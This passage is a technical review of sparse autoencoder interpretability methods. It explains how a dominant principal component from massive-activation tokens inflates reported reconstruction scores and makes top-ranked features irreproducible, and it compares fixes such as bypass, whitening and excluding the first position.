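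The drop in reconstruction quality may be more serious than the small differences in score make it seem. If a score of 1 means that the SAE does no harm to the model's predictions, whitening more than doubled the harm for ReLU SAEs and tripled it for TopK SAEs. Gao and colleagues warn that scores of this kind are high even for poor reconstructions. Their largest SAE scored 98.2%, yet inserting it into GPT-4 raised the loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

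Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that reconstruction suffers because whitening gives noisy directions as much weight as informative ones. This can only be part of the explanation, because they measure reconstruction error on the original scale, where strong directions still count more. Whitening also subtracts the mean, and they did not test centring alone. Centring is unlikely to have produced the gains in the Pythia models, because their $\gamma$ is low, but for Gemma the experiment cannot separate the effect of centring from that of the rest of whitening.

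## Massive activations in sparse autoencoder training and evaluation

Centring removes an offset that all tokens share, but not the variance that the few tokens with massive activations ("giant tokens") add along one direction. Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of the ten language models mentioned earlier, where PC1 holds most of the variance. They found that this direction distorts both the measure of how much variance an SAE explains and the assessment of which of its features matter most to the model, two common ways of judging an SAE.

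### How one direction hides the error in the others

The usual measure of an SAE's accuracy is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). If $\hat x$ is the reconstruction of $x$ and $\bar x$ is the mean activation,

$$\mathrm{FVU}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\bar x\rVert^2}$$

Let $w_1$ be PC1's share of the variance. Delisle and Tan call the remaining variance, outside PC1, the content variance. The reconstruction error splits into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it, and the squared lengths of the two parts add up. The total is therefore a weighted average:

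$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}=w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}}+(1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, because errors along such a long direction would dominate the training loss. The first term is then close to zero, which leaves

$$\frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}}{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}}\approx\frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

This ratio is the dominance factor. In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1's share of the variance, $w_1$, is 99.888%, so the content accounts for 0.112% and the factor is about 890. The SAE misses 33% of the content variance, but that is only 0.037% of the total (0.33 × 0.112%), so the SAE appears to explain 99.96% of the variance. An SAE that reconstructed PC1 perfectly and ignored everything else would score 99.89%.

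The table shows five of the ten models. Its last two columns give the share of features that recur when the SAE is trained again from a different random start.

| Model | PC1 share | Total FVU | Content FVU | Ratio | 50 most important features that recur | All features that recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 32 | 5.5% | 46.6% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 26 | 6.0% | 62.9% |
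| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 31 | 39.5% | 66.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 892 | 6.0% | 47.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 3.3 | 92.0% | 58.1% |

The Qwen SAE ranks first of the five by total FVU but last by content FVU, while the Gemma SAE ranks last by total FVU and second by content FVU.

The dominance factor also depends on text length. Delisle and Tan evaluated a published SAE for Pythia-160M on texts of 128, 512 and 2,049 tokens. Its total FVU rose from 2.4% to 6.3% to 11.9%, although its content FVU fell slightly, from 19.4% to 17.8%. The ratio of PC1 variance to content variance fell from 7.1 to 2.0 to 0.49, or about fourfold each time text length quadrupled. One would expect this if each text contains a roughly fixed number of giant tokens.

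Most of the experiments used short texts, averaging about 77 tokens. If the same scaling holds for other models, the factor at 2,048 tokens would be only about 2 for GPT-2 but still above 30 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Total FVU is therefore not comparable between studies that use different text lengths.

### Important features that do not recur

Delisle and Tan measured a feature's importance by setting it to zero in the SAE's reconstruction and recording how much the language model's loss increased. They counted a feature as recurring in another training run if that run produced a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original's. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features did not recur, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

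The most important features were less reproducible than average in seven of the ten models. The exceptions were the two Gemma models, in which PC1 is weakest, and Pythia-70M, which showed almost no difference. The problem is confined to the top of the ranking. Among GPT-2's 150 most important features, the share that recurs is close to the average for all features. But researchers often pick features from the top of such a ranking, for example when tracing how a model computes an answer.

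This happens because a TopK SAE can reconstruct a single direction in more than one way. If a token has the value 1,000 along PC1, one feature that points along PC1 can reproduce it with an activation of 1,000. Two features at 60° to PC1, on opposite sides of it, can also reproduce it if each has an activation of 1,000. Each contributes 500 along PC1, and their perpendicular components, 866 and −866, cancel.

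The sideways direction can be any direction perpendicular to PC1, and the angle can vary too, so there are infinitely many exact solutions. All solutions that stay within the limit on active features have the same TopK loss. A second training run might use a sideways direction perpendicular to the first run's. Features from the two runs would then have a cosine similarity of cos² 60° = 0.25, far too low to count as a match.

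Deleting one feature of such a pair leaves 500 along PC1 and 866 perpendicular to it. The squared error is the same as from deleting both features, and three-quarters of it is perpendicular to PC1. If the features are at 75° to PC1, deleting one causes 3.7 times as much squared error as deleting both. A feature can therefore appear very important because it cancels the perpendicular component of another feature, even if neither represents anything in the text.

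The trained SAEs fit this account. Delisle and Tan found 38 to 106 features per model that were partly aligned with PC1, and they call these features tiles. Tiles make up about 1% of the live features, and at most 2.6% of them recur. On giant tokens in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active features were at least slightly aligned with PC1. Features that point almost exactly along PC1 recurred in every run, but five of the ten SAEs had none.

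To check whether broken cancellation causes the damage, they deleted only the part of each important feature perpendicular to PC1, which leaves the reconstruction of PC1 intact. In the four models they highlight, this did 88% to 100% as much damage as deleting the whole feature.

The ranking also depends on how a feature is deleted. When Delisle and Tan replaced each feature's activation with another of its nonzero values instead of zero, 83% of the top 50 features recurred in GPT-2, but only 27.5% did in Pythia-1.4B. Leaving the first position out of the loss used for the ranking raised GPT-2's figure from 5.5% to 70% without retraining. Much of the irreproducibility in GPT-2's ranking therefore comes from damage at the first position, but this does not explain the problem in every model.

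### What a magnitude penalty changes

A penalty on the size of the activations, $\beta\sum_j z_j$, favours the aligned feature over the pair in the example, because the aligned feature reconstructs the vector with a total activation of 1,000, while the pair needs 2,000. In general, if every feature's direction has length 1, the activations that reconstruct a vector must add up to at least the vector's length, and they reach this minimum only if every active feature points in the vector's direction.

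Adding this penalty to GPT-2's TopK SAEs raised the share of the top 50 that recur from 6.4% to 94.9%. The average number of active features stayed near 64 and content FVU at 13.9%. In a wider comparison of eight models, ReLU SAEs, which normally have such a penalty, had shares of 95% to 100% in every model. JumpReLU SAEs had the same problem as TopK SAEs, as did BatchTopK SAEs, which choose the largest activations across a whole batch.

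However, the penalty increased the number of partly aligned features in GPT-2 from 65 to 1,307 per run, instead of replacing the tiles with a single aligned feature as the simple argument predicts. The share of partly aligned features that recur across runs rose from 3% to 72%. The penalty evidently leads different runs to similar directions outside PC1 as well, which the argument about a single isolated direction does not explain.

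The penalty strength also has to be chosen carefully. In a separate GPT-2 experiment that limited gradient size, the same value of $\beta$ left a median of only 53 live features and a content FVU of about 100%.

### Taking PC1 out of the SAE

Delisle and Tan propose leaving PC1 to a separate path, which they call bypass. If $v_1$ is the direction of PC1 and $\mu$ the mean, the SAE receives

$$x_\perp=(x-\mu)-\big(v_1\cdot(x-\mu)\big)\,v_1$$

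and its reconstruction of $x_\perp$ is then added to $\mu$ and the original PC1 component. The language model still needs that component. Replacing it with its average raised Qwen-2.5-7B's loss from 2.58 to 8.44.

With bypass, the share of the top 50 that recur rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the seven affected models. Content FVU fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other eight models compared.

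Bypass stores one extra number per token, so a fair comparison requires reducing the number of active features from 64 to 63. The table compares bypass with other treatments on this basis, although per-token normalisation still stores two extra numbers. The loss is the language model's loss when it runs on the SAE's reconstruction.

| Treatment | Numbers stored per token | GPT-2: content FVU | GPT-2: loss | Qwen-2.5-7B: content FVU | Qwen-2.5-7B: content FVU without giant tokens | Qwen-2.5-7B: loss |
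|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 13.7% | 4.114 | 32.3% | 27.8% | 2.505 |
| Bypass | 63 + 1 | 13.4% | 4.116 | 20.2% | 23.6% | 2.465 |
| Whitening | 64 | 13.4% | 4.136 | 19.6% | 22.8% | 2.465 |
| Per-token normalisation | 64 + 2 | 13.8% | 4.129 | 47.4% | – | 2.656 |
| Training without giant tokens | 64 | 7,687% | 5.320 | 25,329% | 34.3% | 2.866 |

Bypass and whitening are about equally good for Qwen, though whitening makes the total error 2.4 times as large. None of the treatments lowers the loss for GPT-2, so the main benefit of bypass there is that the important features recur.

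An SAE trained without giant tokens reconstructs them very poorly. A content FVU of 25,329% means that the squared error is 253 times the content variance. Excluding giant tokens from training is acceptable only if one also excludes them when using the SAE. Even then, for Qwen, it made the reconstruction of ordinary tokens worse than no treatment did.

The cause may be the false offset described earlier, which arises when giant tokens shift the mean. In Qwen-2.5-7B, 1.9% of tokens are giant and PC1 holds 99.9% of the variance, so this offset should account for about 94% of an ordinary token's squared distance from the mean. The measured share along PC1 is 95%. For GPT-2, the same calculation gives 30%, and the measured share is 31%.

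In Qwen-2.5-7B, the offset has a length of about 280, while an ordinary token's content has a length of about 65. The SAE's bias learns too slowly to correct the offset, moving by at most about 6 during training. Removing giant tokens from the training data does not help if the mean still includes them. Bypass removes the offset because the offset lies along PC1. This probably contributes to the gain on ordinary tokens. On those tokens, the untreated SAE used an average of 27 of its 64 active features on directions aligned with PC1.

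### Leaving out the first position

The simplest treatment is to discard the first token of each text. The table shows PC1's share of the variance for each set of tokens Delisle and Tan left out.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start token added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
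| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |

Dropping the first position removes all massive activations from Llama-3.1-8B's data only if each text begins with the model's usual start token. Without that token, massive activations presumably also form at later positions.

For an existing SAE, one can rank features by importance without retraining or changing the SAE, leaving out every feature whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01. This excludes 0.7% to 3.9% of the live features. In the nine models with full results, 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 recur. Excluding these features does not improve the reconstruction, so one still has to report content FVU.

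### What bypass does not improve

Bypass hardly changes the share of all SAE features that recur, which is 44% to 68% with it and 47% to 66% without it. Giant tokens therefore explain why the most important features fail to recur, but not why so many others also fail to.

Bypass also makes little difference to sparse probing. When Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on 20 SAE features to recognise sentiment, news topics and emotions, bypass changed the average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model. This is unsurprising, because PC1 holds almost no information about these categories. Classifiers that used only PC1 scored 38% to 40%, close to chance. Those that used the full activations scored 79% to 87%, and their accuracy was almost unchanged when PC1 was removed.

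Bypass slightly lowered the accuracy of single-feature probes in the two models where Sarawatula and Klindt found that whitening improved such probes. The two results come from different tasks and layers, but they suggest that whitening helps by equalising the other directions as well as by shrinking PC1.

To test steering, Delisle and Tan copied the activations of five features from one sentence to another and checked whether the model switched between "is" and "are" to match the new subject. They also tested whether such edits could change which name the model chose as an indirect object. Bypass raised the success rate by more than five percentage points in six of the 17 combinations of model and task they report. The largest gain was for Pythia-1.4B on the verb task, from 0% to 67%. In the other 11 combinations, bypass changed the rate by about two percentage points at most.

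One language model wrote descriptions of the top features, and another tested them. With the bypass, the descriptions became more accurate in GPT-2, three Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B, but less accurate in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The bypass therefore helps most in models where the features that tile PC1 rank highest.

Results for image models are weaker still. In DINOv2-base, PC1 holds 96% of the variance, but bypass lowered content FVU only from 34.3% to 33.3% and reduced the share of all features that recur from 29% to 17%. In a version trained with registers, PC1 holds only 4% of the variance, and total and content FVU were nearly equal.

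### How published SAEs treat giant tokens

The large public collections of SAEs handle these tokens differently. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. The team removed activations with extremely large norms from the training data, but the report does not give the cutoff. These activations occurred most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token.

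Delisle and Tan compared total and content FVU in this collection and four others.

| Collection | Models tested | Treatment | Content FVU divided by total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | GPT-2 | Centre and normalise each token | 1.03 (10.9 on the original scale) |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Leave out start, end and padding tokens | 1.04 to 1.56 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 1B | The same | 1.35 to 2.20 |
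| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | The same | 1.02 to 1.06 |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 8B | Leave out very long vectors | 4 to 220 with all tokens; 1.03 to 1.09 with a cutoff of 5 or 10 times the median length |

OpenAI's SAEs centre each token by subtracting the average of its own coordinates, as LayerNorm does. For most of these collections, reported scores are close to content scores, so the extreme understatement of error found in Qwen-2.5-7B is not typical of published SAEs. Gemma Scope 2 falls in between, with content error typically about twice the reported error.

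Anyone who uses the Qwen SAEs has to apply a similar filter. At layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, including all tokens gave a total FVU above 100%, which is worse than always predicting the mean. At layer 18, one of the SAEs had a total FVU of 22.5% with all tokens and 32.9% without the giant ones. The content FVU was 2,077% with all tokens, even though the total FVU looked better. The missing cutoff matters at layer 30, where a cutoff of 10 times the median length removed the giant tokens but 20 times removed nothing.

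### Features that are nearly always active

If features aligned with PC1 can be arbitrary, one might suspect that other features with no obvious meaning are arbitrary too. Many SAEs have dense features, which activate on more than 10% of tokens even though training is supposed to make features rare. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, argue that these features reflect real structure in the model. ("Latent" is another word for an SAE feature.)

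One study trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and identified the subspace that its dense features span. A new SAE trained on activations with that subspace removed had far fewer dense features. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense features did not have this effect. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense features either.

Dense features often come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. SAE activations cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent a direction along which tokens can have either sign. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues identified several types of pair:

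- Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text.
- Some seem to track the current topic. Changing their activations steered the text towards a topic from the same passage, but the feature's topics in other passages were a poor guide to the result.
- Some lie along directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits. Removing one such pair made the predictions more confident, and the effect shrank when the researchers froze RMSNorm's divisor. This resembles the rescaling that Qiu and colleagues attribute to outlier dimensions.
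- Some lie almost entirely within the leading principal components.

These findings are compatible with the arbitrary tiles. The retraining experiment shows that dense features depend on a real signal in the activations, but not that an SAE must divide this signal among features in one particular way. Removing PC1 before training also makes tiles disappear, so they would pass the same test. The experiments on individual pairs are better evidence that those features have specific functions.

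In Llama-3.1-8B, the tiles are active almost exclusively at the first token, whereas dense features are active throughout a text. In Delisle and Tan's analysis, the most efficient solution would be a pair of dense features pointing in opposite directions exactly along PC1, so being dense is not a reason to discard a feature.

### Checking a new layer

Each layer needs its own measurements. In Pythia-160M, PC1 explained 10% of the variance after the first layer, 93% after the fourth and 6% after the final normalisation. The following sequence combines checks from Simon and colleagues and from Delisle and Tan. Neither group tested the whole sequence, and the thresholds come from a limited set of models.

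1. Collect activations from texts as long as those the SAE will be used on, and record each token's position and vector length.
2. Compute the centre as a geometric median, or as a mean without giant tokens. Apply LayerNorm to a copy of the activations and measure $\gamma$. Start the SAE's bias at the centre, above all if $\gamma$ is high.
3. Measure $w_1$ on the centred activations without LayerNorm. The dominance factor is 2 at a share of 50%, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. In the ten models, important features were less reproducible than average only where the share was at least 93%, but content FVU is worth reporting at any share.
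4. If $w_1$ is high, measure it again without the first position, then without special tokens, and then without vectors longer than about 10 times the median. If the share falls to a few percent, one can leave those tokens out, provided that one also leaves them out when using the SAE.
5. Use bypass if the SAE has to handle giant tokens. If $w_1$ stays high without them, an outlier dimension among ordinary tokens is the likely cause, and it may carry information. Bypass preserves its value but keeps it out of the SAE's features, so whitening may be better if one wants to study it.
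6. Measure the effective rank of the centred activations after LayerNorm, which stops a few long vectors from dominating the result. If it is below about 2% of the number of coordinates, whitening is the safer choice, although it may worsen the reconstruction.
7. Train at least two SAEs from different random starts. If the 50 most important features recur less often than the rest, exclude those aligned with PC1 and rank the features again.
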